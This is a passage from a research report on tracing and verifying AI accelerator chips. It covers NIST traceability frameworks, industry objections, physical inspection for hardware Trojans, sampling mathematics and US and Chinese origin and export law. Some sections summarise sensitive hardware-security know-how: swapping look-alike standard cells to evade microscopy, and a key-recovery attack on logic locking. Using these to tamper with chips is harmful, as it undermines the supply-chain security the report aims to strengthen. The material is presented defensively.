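Theft is harder to catch when the packager reports stolen dies as broken. If it ships 530 packages and reports 40 broken dies, the numbers add up, but it may be selling those 40 dies elsewhere. An auditor would have to see the broken dies or compare the reported loss with normal rates for that process.

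Companies could make these comparisons without a ledger, using signed records that contain hashes of earlier ones. A ledger's main advantage is that no single company controls it, which matters if the participants are rivals or are in countries that distrust each other. Signed records are probably enough between a chip designer and its regular packager.

### NIST's framework and prototype

NIST has been gathering the industry's views on traceability for several years. In April 2024 it held two workshops, one on supply-chain trust and one on digital twins (simulated copies of equipment), where participants proposed more than 120 ideas for standards in total. Their first priority for the supply chain was common definitions of traceability and provenance, according to NIST's *CHIPS R&D Semiconductor Supply Chain Trust and Assurance Data Standards Workshop*.

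Another workshop followed on 15 April 2025, mainly for chipmakers and design-software companies. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, by Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, reports that traceability was the top goal, both for the next year and for 2028–2029. The participants then asked for a meeting on traceability alone that would include their customers.

NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* covers a workshop that NIST held on 27 January 2026. The listed speakers came from Google, Microsoft, Bosch and Volkswagen, among others, and from two US government departments. They broadly agreed that no company could solve the traceability problem alone, but few wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one. They were willing to agree on common terms and interfaces, but not to reveal proprietary data. They did not agree on who should pay,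 and Lightman and colleagues expect consumers to bear most of the cost eventually.

The smaller working groups made more specific proposals. The cloud companies and chipmakers wanted to agree on a minimum set of data within six months, then test it in a trial that would also estimate the cost. The government group wanted regulations that would make suppliers identify themselves by standard company numbers. A record is hard to check if the same packager appears in it under three names.

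NIST then planned to build a prototype, which may cover the whole chain or only one segment. It expects to hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027. If the prototype covers only one segment, packaging would be a good choice, because during packaging a die loses its wafer position and parts from several companies come together.

SEMI has a parallel project called Phase 0, which its chief technology officer, Melissa Grupen-Shemansky, presented at the January workshop (*SEMI Phase 0 Traceability Project*, 2026). The project aims to create an international system for governing chip and company identifiers, with support in both the United States and Europe. It will first seek agreement on what traceability is for and identify gaps in the current structure, then look for gaps in the standards. This order is sensible, but it suggests that a complete system is years away.

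NIST published the final version of its own framework, Internal Report 8536, on 9 September 2026. The July 2025 draft defined five types of record, called make, assemble, ship, receive and employ ("employ" means putting the product into service). Each record identifies the item, the company and the site, and links to earlier records. A hash shows whether anyone has altered an earlier record. An owner can follow the links from a server's "employ" record back to the "make" record of a die.

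The draft also required each record to include both when the event happened and when somebody recorded it. An auditor could compare the two, since an entry that a company added six months after the supposed event deserves more suspicion than one it made the same day.

The final report does not require a central database. Pease, Wallace and colleagues, in *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, describe the report as a conceptual approach that each industry can adapt, so a company cannot be certified against it. They say that NIST released the report alongside a reference implementation in Python, but NIST's announcement, *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*, said the code was still in final review and would be published once approved.

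### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) criticised the draft in comments dated 3 October 2025. Its members earn more than 99% of the US industry's revenue, so a voluntary framework is unlikely to succeed without them.

The association's main objection was confidentiality. Chip companies treat the identity of their suppliers as a trade secret, and a customer may also be a competitor. The association gives the example of a customer who learns which outside company helped design a chip, hires away the engineers, and replaces the chip with one of its own. Someone could also query the system in bulk to map a company's sales, suppliers and customers.

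The association also objected to the burden. Making a chip can require as many as 300 different inputs and more than 50 classes of equipment, and the chip may cross up to seven borders. The association complained that the draft assumed manufacturers sell their chips directly to equipment makers, and so left out distributors and design companies without factories. This omission was serious for AI chips because NVIDIA is one of those design companies and sells partly through distributors.

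The association's third objection was that records alone cannot reliably reveal tampering, especially by a skilled and well-funded adversary. Finding a malicious change may require physically inspecting a chip and comparing it with a trusted reference chip, which the association considers too slow and expensive for general use.

To address the confidentiality problem, the association suggested that a traceability system store only links between a chip and the data about it. The data's owner would keep the data and decide who may see it, and the system would limit who can make queries and how many they can make. At SEMI's standards summit in October 2025, a speaker from the Provenance Chain Network also presented ways to share information with authorised users without exposing manufacturing details, according to SEMI (2025).

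NIST's final framework is close to this. It requires no central store, companies choose what to disclose, and the links use hashes so that suppliers need not reveal trade secrets, as NIST explained in a webinar announcement. The draft had already let companies keep their internal data private, so the two sides disagreed less than the tone of the comments suggests.

Hashing a record does not always keep it secret. Suppose a hidden record contains only a wafer number, and there are 100,000 possible numbers. A rival could hash all 100,000 in well under a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing prevents this. The pattern of links may still show that one company ships to another, and roughly how often, so limits on queries are also necessary.

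Leaving data with its owner also means the buyer may lose access to it if the supplier refuses a request, goes bankrupt or deletes its files. A standard could require suppliers to keep the records for as long as the chips are likely to be in use, and to deposit a hash of each record with a third party when they create it. The supplier could still lose the data, but could not later replace it with an altered version without detection.

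A short record for each die, memory stack and package seems affordable for AI accelerators. The dies in an accelerator are worth thousands of dollars, a package contains perhaps a dozen major parts, and the big manufacturers already track those parts for quality control. The same record would not be worth keeping for a 10-cent power regulator, and a full history of every chemical would be wasteful for most buyers.

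The association is right about tampering, but that is a reason to add inspection rather than to do without records. Good records would help with resold rejects and diverted shipments, which are more common problems than malicious circuits.

### Suppliers who work together

Comparing entries from two companies works only if the companies don't collude to falsify them. Rekhi and colleagues analyse such collusion by first assuming that all the relevant suppliers are corrupt, then removing one at a time and rating the group that remains. A larger group can insert more hardware Trojans, which makes it more likely that at least one will escape detection.

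Rekhi and colleagues also apply the method to theft of a chip's design. One defence is *logic locking*, in which the designer adds gates so that the circuit works only after someone loads a secret key. A foundry can then print extra chips but cannot make them work. However, the designer has the unlocked design and the provisioning company has the key, so neither needs to attack the lock. Engineers at a factory or test house may also recognise parts of the locked circuit from earlier products. Rekhi and colleagues conclude that design theft is a threat at every stage of the supply chain.

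A foundry that wants to sell surplus chips would find its most useful partner in whoever provisions the chips. Together they could make working chips with valid keys, and the surplus would be nearly impossible to tell from the official product unless the manufacturer compared the number of certificates with the number of wafers.

Records are therefore stronger when the entries come from independent companies. For Blackwell, TSMC both makes the wafers and packages the dies, so its count of dies entering packaging is not an independent check on its count of dies leaving the foundry. Nothing suggests that TSMC's records are false, and it has a lot to lose from a scandal. Still, a standard meant for rival states should treat the two counts as one source and call for another from the test house or an on-site auditor.

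### Keys that cannot be replaced

Most of these records depend on digital signatures, which can become unsafe as mathematics advances. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws that had always been present in some of the cryptography used on the internet. The flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

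The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so it is too early to tell whether any AI chip is exposed. But the announcement is a good reason to ask what would happen if a chip's signature algorithm failed. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. They can do much of this by changing software, but the start-up code in a finished chip cannot be changed.

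Someone who could forge a chip's signatures could impersonate the chip from anywhere, without a probe or an expensive laboratory. If they could forge the manufacturer's signature, they could create certificates for chips that never existed. The worst case would be a failure of the algorithm that the start-up code uses to check firmware, because the chip would then accept an attacker's firmware as genuine and no update could fix the check.

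A chip's secret random number can still be useful after its original signature algorithm is broken. In a DICE chip, updated firmware could use a value derived from that number to make a new key pair for a post-quantum algorithm, provided the chip has enough memory. The manufacturer would have to certify the new key while the old signature is still reliable. Once forgery is practical, the manufacturer could tell a real chip from an impostor over a network only if it had recorded a PUF fingerprint or some other secret at the factory. Otherwise, someone would have to visit the machine.

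If a signature algorithm is broken, forgers could fake old provenance records. In 2032, for example, a forger might create a convincing delivery note with a 2026 signature. A shared ledger would help expose the forgery, because many companies would have copies from 2026 that lack the note, provided the ledger's hash function is still sound. Companies that keep their own files could get much of the same protection by re-signing them with a newer algorithm before the old one fails.

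A standard should require each chip's record to list the algorithms behind its identity key, its firmware check and its manufacturer's certificate. Owners could then find the affected machines within hours of learning that an algorithm is weak. New designs should also be able to check post-quantum signatures from the first instruction they run. Caliptra's second version includes a circuit for this. These signatures take up to about 4,600 bytes, compared with roughly 100 for a common older type. The extra size matters little in a data-centre GPU but more in a small treaty-verification chip, which may also have to stay in service much longer.

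## Inspecting a chip to check its origin and design

Records and labels indicate a chip's origin, but somebody has to look inside to confirm it. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) describes investigating a failed batch of memory cards. The cards were supposedly all the same product from the same brand, but when Huang dissolved the packaging in acid, the chips inside varied widely, and some seemed to come from unauthorised production runs.

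Inspectors can check whether a die came from the foundry named in its record, and whether its circuit matches the design file. Checking the circuit is much harder because a malicious change may affect only two or three logic gates. In current AI chips, neighbouring transistors are about 50 nm apart and the finest wires about 30 nm apart. The name of a manufacturing process, such as "4 nm", doesn't correspond to any particular dimension. Some parts are smaller still. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors* describes prototype transistors with a silicon channel 5 nm thick.

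| Method | Finest detail | What it can reveal | Does the chip survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical fingerprint | No image | Extra circuitry that changes power use or timing | Yes |
| Infrared photograph | About 1,000 nm | A substituted die, or a large added block | Yes |
| Synchrotron X-ray | 19 nm on a whole die, 4 nm on a cut-out sample | Changed wiring in a small area | Only if nobody has to cut out a sample |
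| Electron microscope | A few nm | Changed logic gates across a die | No |

### Electrical fingerprints

The cheapest check needs only test equipment. Engineers feed the chip a fixed series of inputs and measure its power use, or how long signals take to cross parts of the circuit. Added transistors draw a little current and slow the signals on the wires they connect to. The measurements can take minutes and don't damage the chip.

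IBM researchers proposed this method in 2007, and in simulations they detected Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the surrounding circuit. But each of Blackwell's compute dies has about 104 billion transistors, and a ten-thousandth of that is about 10 million, far more than a Trojan needs. Engineers can improve their chances by activating one small region at a time, but they still have to distinguish a Trojan from the normal variation between chips, the same variation that makes a PUF work.

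A matching PUF fingerprint shows that a chip is the one the factory registered, but a sabotaged chip can also have a working PUF. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) therefore treats correct manufacture and a secure root of trust as separate assumptions.

To look for Trojans, engineers also need a *golden reference*, which here means a group of chips known to be clean. They can measure several chips and then take them apart to confirm that they match the design. Without that step, they could miss a Trojan from an altered mask, because all the fingerprints would agree.

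### Infrared light

Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm, which ordinary camera sensors can still detect faintly. Huang removed the infrared filter from a consumer camera, lit the backs of chips with 1,070 nm LEDs, and photographed the lowest metal layer through the silicon. Exposures of a few seconds are enough, and the chips can stay on their circuit boards. Earlier researchers had used a machine that cost about a million dollars.

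The wavelength limits the detail to about a micron (1,000 nm). A logic gate made in a 28 nm process is about 0.8 microns tall, and on a current AI chip a single pixel would cover dozens of gates. Huang could identify large blocks such as memories and data converters, and expects to measure a memory block to within a few rows or columns even on processes below 10 nm. That should be enough to catch a substituted die or an undeclared revision.

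An inspector has to expose the back of the silicon to photograph it. Data-centre GPUs usually have their compute dies mounted face down, so this would mean removing the heat sink and any lid. The memory stacks next to the compute dies would be harder to check, because the upper dies in a stack hide the lower ones.

To catch smaller Trojans, Huang suggests combining an infrared photograph with a self-test. A Trojan could include circuitry that fakes the right answers, but if the test mixes enough of the chip's internal state into a checksum, that circuitry would have to be large enough to show up in the photograph. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits of state would suffice at 28 nm. Newer processes would need more bits.

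### X-rays

An ordinary X-ray shows the size of a die and its bond wires but little of the circuit. Commercial X-ray tomography machines, which build a 3D image from many angles, typically have a resolution between 300 nm and 1 micron, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). The researchers' laboratory equipment resolved 160 nm features on a chip made with the old 130 nm process. Imaging about 1,200 cubic microns, a cube roughly 11 microns wide, took just over 10 hours, though they think two hours would have been enough.

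Finer images require a synchrotron, a building-sized particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. In a technique called *ptychography*, operators move the chip through the beam in small overlapping steps and record how it scatters the X-rays at each step. A computer then reconstructs the image. In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2021) used ptychography on a chip from a 16 nm process and compared part of one metal layer with the design file. When they planted a false wiring pattern in the file, their software found the mismatch.

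Holler and colleagues' sharpest scan, at 19 nm, took 60 hours to cover a circle 40 microns across. At that rate, a square millimetre would take about five and a half years, and an 800 mm² die, about the size of the largest GPU dies, would take about 4,400 years. They thought better equipment could make the useful part of the beam 10,000 times stronger, enough to scan a square millimetre at 50 nm in under 30 hours. The GPU die could still take more than two years, and 50 nm is too coarse to show its finest wires.

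In 2024 many of the same researchers reached a world-record resolution of 4 nm, but they first cut a sample less than 5 microns wide out of the chip, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), co-author Anthony Levi says that, after a few upgrades, there is "no real barrier" to offering even finer imaging as a service. But these methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection, according to a paper Levi co-wrote, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*. For now, X-rays are best for examining a small area that inspectors already suspect.

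### Four chips against their design files

Electron microscopes can resolve modern transistors, but electrons barely penetrate the chip's surface, so technicians have to remove layers to reach the circuit, which destroys the chip.

The most informative public test of this method is Puschner, Moos and colleagues' *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented in May 2023. A red team made secret changes and a blue team tried to find them. The researchers had both the chips and the design files because Moos had earlier designed four chips and had them manufactured in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the red team altered the files because finished chips couldn't be altered.

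The red team changed ten *standard cells* (small ready-made circuits such as logic gates) at random positions in each file, for a total of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. In each file, four changes replaced a logic cell with empty filler, so the real chip seemed to contain an extra cell. The other six replaced a logic cell with a different one.

The blue team didn't know what had changed or where. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and stitched the images together. Software then lined up the images with the design file and cropped out an image of each cell. Where the file showed filler, the software looked for *vias*, the small vertical contacts that logic cells have and filler lacks. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference image of the same cell type and then compared their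 via patterns.

The table includes a 2026 reanalysis of the same images, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues' *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Added cells found, 2023 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
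| False alarms for added cells, 2023 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found, 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The team also raised 517 false alarms in total, about one for every 6,600 cells. Dirt caused some of them, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The researchers thought a clean room, a better microscope and better software would help.

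This is a good result for small chips, but the method would be hard to scale up. At the 28 nm chip's rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image an 800 mm² die, and a die with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms for people to check. A laboratory could split the imaging among many microscopes, but smaller features also need higher magnification.

The red team also chose its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose the ones that are hardest to see.

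### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues wanted to know whether the misses at 28 nm came from poor images or from the cells themselves. They averaged 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the via patterns of cells that had the same width but different functions. A pair scores 0.75 if 12 of 16 vias match, and 1 if the patterns are identical. The average score was 0.50 at 28 nm and between 0.35 and 0.37 on the older processes.

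Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. This test was easier than the original because the planted changes were already public. On the 65 nm chip, the software misidentified thousands of bright spots as vias, and the older method worked much better there. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods.

But they also found pairs of cells that neither method could tell apart. Five pairs at 28 nm had identical via patterns, as did one pair at 40 nm and one at 90 nm. In most of these pairs, the two cells have opposite functions. For example, some buffers, which pass a signal on unchanged, look the same in the 28 nm images as some inverters, which flip it.

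To show what an attacker could do with this, the researchers laid out a small open-source processor called Ibex and swapped a few gates in the circuit that checks privileges. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered chip. Any test that included a forbidden operation would expose the alteration, and a version that stayed dormant until triggered would need many more changes.

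Better microscopes would solve only part of this problem. Some techniques can show how manufacturers *doped* the silicon (added impurities to control how it conducts), which might distinguish cells with the same vias. Inspectors would also need them to catch an attacker who changed only the doping, which ordinary electron microscope images do not show. But using these techniques across a whole die would be costly and difficult.

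Chip designers can solve this problem with far fewer resources by avoiding the look-alike cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and worsened its timing by 0.047%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A standard could reasonably require new designs to exclude these cells, although this wouldn't help with existing chips.

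No comparable test appears to cover a process newer than 28 nm, which foundries introduced around 2011. The X-ray work at 16 nm covered only small areas. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink, but they had data from only one 28 nm cell library. There is therefore no public evidence that inspectors could reliably find a few changed gates in a current AI accelerator.

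### The TSMC silicon in Huawei's processor

Identifying the foundry is easier, because its manufacturing process affects the whole die. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card, ground down its Ascend 910B processor and concluded that TSMC had made the silicon. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies latest AI processors were made by TSMC* (2024) first reported the finding. TSMC had been barred from making chips for Huawei since September 2020, and most observers had assumed that the 910B came from SMIC, a Chinese foundry.

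TechInsights hasn't published its full reasoning on the 910B, but its earlier work suggests how analysts make such an identification. Its *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, on the original version of the chip, covers the manufacturing process, the stack of metal layers and the memory cells. Foundries differ in the shape and size of these features, so an analyst can compare them with those of chips of known origin. Inspectors can do this without the designer's files, which they would need to search for small Trojans.

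A teardown can't show how or when the silicon reached Huawei. heise online's *Surprise* listed three possibilities: Huawei had stockpiled the chips before the ban, TSMC was still making them for Huawei, either directly or through another company, or SMIC had become better at copying TSMC's process. TSMC said it had shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020.

Order records identified a customer to investigate, which the teardown alone would not have done. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the Huawei processor, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2024). TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. Reuters could not determine how the chip ended up in the Huawei processor. The case led to a US export rule for foundries.

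A few samples also can't show how many such chips exist. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* gives a figure of two million, while Notebookcheck puts it at nearly three million. Samples can't establish that all chips with the same name came from the same factory, either. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* covered photographs of a 910B die and attributed the die to SMIC. One of the attributions may be wrong, or Huawei may have sold chips from both TSMC and SMIC under one name.

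In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* reported that TechInsights had also found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C. TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, not one made more recently. If so, a new processor can contain an older die, which is a good reason to keep separate records for the die and the package.

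TechInsights, which sells its reports to subscribers, announced that it had completed its initial analyses of the 910C (TechInsights, 2025) but did not publish them. A regulator that relies on such an analysis should ask for the images and the reference chips so that a second laboratory can repeat the comparison.

### How many chips to inspect

Because microscopy destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample of each batch. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a large batch is altered. A randomly chosen chip is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that all *n* chips in a sample are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a probability of at least *c* of finding an altered chip, inspectors need

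1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ *c*

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the smallest sample:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 1% of the chips are altered and the inspectors want a 95% chance of sampling at least one of them, they need *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, which rounds up to 299 chips. At $30,000 each, they would destroy about $9 million worth of GPUs. For a batch of only 1,000 chips with ten altered, the exact number is lower, at 258, because each clean chip the inspectors remove raises the share of altered chips among those left.

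The 95% is the chance that a sample of this size would include at least one altered chip if 1% of the batch were altered, not the chance that a batch that passes is clean.

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognise one only with probability *d*, then *p* becomes *pd*. The blue team found half of the replaced cells at 28 nm, and with *d* = 0.5 inspectors would need to sample twice as many chips.

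| Situation, at 95% confidence | Chips to inspect |
| --- | --- |
| Altered mask, so every chip is affected | 1 |
| 1% altered, perfect detection | 299 |
| 1% altered, half of altered chips recognised | 598 |
| 0.1% altered, perfect detection | 2,995 |
| One altered chip in a batch of 10,000, perfect detection | 9,500 |

Even the figure of 598 may be too optimistic, because it assumes that each miss is independent. Dust hides different cells on different chips, so a second sample helps. But if an attacker used look-alike cells, inspectors would miss the same change on every chip, however many they inspected.

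To check for foundry sabotage that affects every chip, as in the first row, a laboratory could spend months on one or two chips instead of days on hundreds. It would need separate samples for each plant and each version of the masks. Larger samples are needed for problems that affect only some chips, such as a packager mixing in dies from another source. An infrared photograph might be enough to detect those problems.

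If an attacker alters a single chip, sampling will probably miss it. In a batch of 10,000, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including it. A buyer can do better by checking every chip with nondestructive methods and by randomly assigning chips to the most sensitive machines, so that a supplier can't know where an altered one will end up. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique provides enough protection and recommends stronger checks for more critical chips.

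### Hiding the design from the foundry

Designers can also try to prevent tampering by hiding what the circuit does, so that a foundry can't tell where a Trojan would be useful. One way is logic locking, the secret-key defence against overproduction. The designer might insert an XOR gate into a wire and connect its other input to one bit of the key. If that bit is 0, the gate passes the signal unchanged, and if it is 1, the gate flips it. The foundry makes the gates without ever receiving the key.

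In 2015 Princeton researchers published an attack that recovers such keys. The attacker needs the locked design and one working chip, and proceeds as follows:

1. Software finds an input for which two possible keys would give different outputs.
2. The attacker feeds this input to the working chip and records the output.
3. The software rules out every key that would have given a different output.
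4. The process repeats until all the remaining keys make the circuit behave identically.

One query can eliminate a huge number of keys, so the attack is often fast. Designers responded with locks in which each query rules out only one wrong key, so finding a 64-bit key could take up to 2⁶⁴ queries. But a wrong key then causes errors on very few inputs, so an attacker may be satisfied with a key that is nearly right. Attackers can also look for and remove the distinctive circuitry these locks add. Newer locks address these weaknesses, but researchers have broken some of them too.

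The defenders' best argument is that a lock could protect the first production run, because the foundry has no working chip to query until the first chips are activated. After that, the foundry could buy an activated chip, recover the key and alter later runs. Huang notes that a few extra gates can bypass a simple lock once someone knows the key.

XOR locks can also make inspection harder, because they add many XOR gates and their opposites, XNOR gates. The two gates were one of the most similar-looking pairs in all four cell libraries that Dorschel and colleagues studied. A designer who uses this kind of lock should choose versions of the two gates that inspectors can tell apart under a microscope.

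*TroLLoc* (2024) combines locking with layout hardening, which leaves an attacker as little free space and wiring room as possible. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* tested layout defences on designs for a 7 nm process, in a contest between four teams totalling 23 chip designers and a red team of three. Even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. Filling the free space also doesn't stop an attacker from replacing an existing cell with a look-alike.

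In *split manufacturing*, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest metal layers, and a second, trusted factory adds the upper layers. This hides some of the connections between the chip's millions of cells from the first foundry. However, design software places connected cells close together to keep wires short. In 2013, researchers showed that an attacker could use this to guess many of the missing connections by matching each loose end with a nearby one.

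Designers can counter this by moving cells apart or by leaving more of the wiring to the second factory, but both make the chip slower or larger. They can also choose which wires to hide so that each sensitive gate looks the same as, for example, nine others. An attacker who wants to alter the sensitive gate must then either guess, with a one-in-ten chance of being right, or alter all ten, which leaves more changes for an inspector to find.

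Split manufacturing is probably impractical for leading AI chips. The trusted factory would have to align its layers with the first foundry's to within a small fraction of a micron, and the foundry would have to hand over half-finished wafers and share responsibility for defects. Alignment is easier if the split is made higher up, where the wires are thicker, but the first foundry then sees more of the circuit. The small reporting chip used under a treaty would be a better candidate, because more factories can match its older process.

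## Laws that ask where a chip was made and where it is

Which company made a chip's silicon, which country it comes from for customs purposes and where it is now are separate legal questions, and different officials decide them on different evidence. Even a perfect manufacturing record therefore does not give a chip a single legal place of origin.

A Blackwell GPU could have compute dies made at TSMC's Arizona plant in 2025, be packaged in Taiwan, and end up in a data centre in Malaysia.

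| Question | Answer for this GPU | Who needs the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which foundry made it? | TSMC, a Taiwanese company, at a plant in the United States | A government buyer |
| Which country does it come from? | Taiwan under US customs practice, the United States under Chinese practice | A customs office |
| Where is it now? | Malaysia | An export-control agency |

If a smuggler moved the GPU to Shenzhen tomorrow, only the last answer would change.

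### The foundry

Section 5949 of the US defence act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies: the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban starts on 23 December 2027. The FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing regulations, sets out the details in a proposed rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). The commerce and defence secretaries can add other companies with ties to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

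The ban applies to every chip in a product, however cheap. An AI server with TSMC-made GPUs could be banned because of a YMTC storage drive or a 10-cent power regulator. For national security systems and other systems the government designates as critical, the ban also covers products that use a product containing such a chip. The council gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone containing a banned chip.

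The evidence required is modest. Before bidding, a seller must make a "reasonable inquiry" into its products. If it doesn't know where a chip came from, it asks its supplier to inquire and certify the answer, and the supplier may have to ask its own supplier. A seller acting in good faith can rely on the certificate unless it has reason to doubt it. Nobody has to commission an outside audit. A contractor that later finds or suspects a banned chip has 72 hours to report it. The report must name the plants that designed, made, packaged and tested the chip, if the contractor knows them.

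The council considered requiring a hardware bill of materials (a list of a product's parts) but decided that too few companies use them and that the cost would be too high. It expects the penalties for false certification to deter cheating. It estimates that 45,900 contractors will each spend about 12 hours a year on inquiries and certificates, and 229,500 subcontractors about four hours each. That is enough time to send out questionnaires but not to trace dies back to wafers. A distributor that unknowingly bought relabelled SMIC chips could falsely certify them in good faith.

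Some companies nevertheless expect the law to create a market for traceability. Daniel DiMase of the tag maker Aerocyonics told Semiconductor Engineering that Section 5949 and other rules point to a future where traceability is "no longer optional". The proposed rule doesn't make traceability mandatory, but large contractors might, because they sign the certificate and face the penalties. Basoco's former employer gave its chips readable identifiers only after the company that built the final system insisted on them.

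The public could comment on the proposal until 20 April 2026. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* (2026) describes the proposal as the second of three steps, and no final rule appears to have followed yet. Agencies can keep equipment they already have, and commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until 23 December 2028. Agency heads can also grant renewable waivers of up to two years.

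Foundries themselves have had a separate duty since January 2025. After TSMC silicon turned up in Huawei's processor, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a due-diligence rule for foundries and packagers. When a foundry exports an advanced logic chip (roughly, one from a 16 nm process or newer), BIS presumes that it is a restricted AI chip. The foundry can overturn the presumption in any of three ways:

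- The chip's designer is on an approved list or otherwise qualifies as trusted.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company attests to the same limit.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. These attestations are also declarations, but an inspector can check them fairly easily because die area and the manufacturing process limit how many transistors fit. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, so an inspector could detect a false claim that it falls under the limit.

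The rule appears to remain in force. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind a much broader AI export rule issued in the same week as this rule, which it left in place. As published, the rule treated designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries as trusted until 13 April 2026, after which they had to apply for approval.

### The country of origin

US customs assigns a product to the country where it last underwent *substantial transformation*, meaning it became a new article with a different name, character or use. For chips, customs has generally decided that this happens during packaging, which turns a bare die into a component that can be soldered to a board.

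Chinese customs determines a chip's origin by the last step that changed its four-digit tariff heading. Printing circuits on a blank wafer changes the heading, but packaging doesn't, because bare dies and packaged chips share heading 8542. The origin is therefore the country of the wafer plant. The China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers this in April 2025, as China was raising its duty on American goods to 125%. Chinese customs treated an analogue chip made in Texas and packaged in Malaysia as American, while US customs treated it as Malaysian. The Chinese duty didn't apply to a GPU that TSMC had made in Taiwan for NVIDIA.

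In January 2025 the United States raised its duty on Chinese semiconductors to 50%. US customs normally treats a chip as coming from the country where it was packaged, so an importer would avoid this duty on SMIC dies packaged in Malaysia but owe $500,000 on a $1 million shipment of TSMC dies packaged in China. Section 5949 has the opposite effect, because it would bar a US agency from buying the SMIC chips but not the TSMC ones.

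Tariff rates have changed repeatedly, and in December 2025 US trade officials scheduled another increase on Chinese chips for June 2027. In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced AI chips regardless of origin, with exemptions that include chips for American data centres. Many AI chips arrive mounted in servers, and customs then has to decide the origin of the server.

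An importer normally proves origin with a declaration and commercial documents. The traceability records described earlier could settle a dispute, but US customs would need the packaging record and Chinese customs would need the wafer record. A "Made in Taiwan" label should therefore also state which step took place there.

### The Chip Security Act

A chip's customs paperwork can be correct without showing where the chip went next. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify several smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more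 than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

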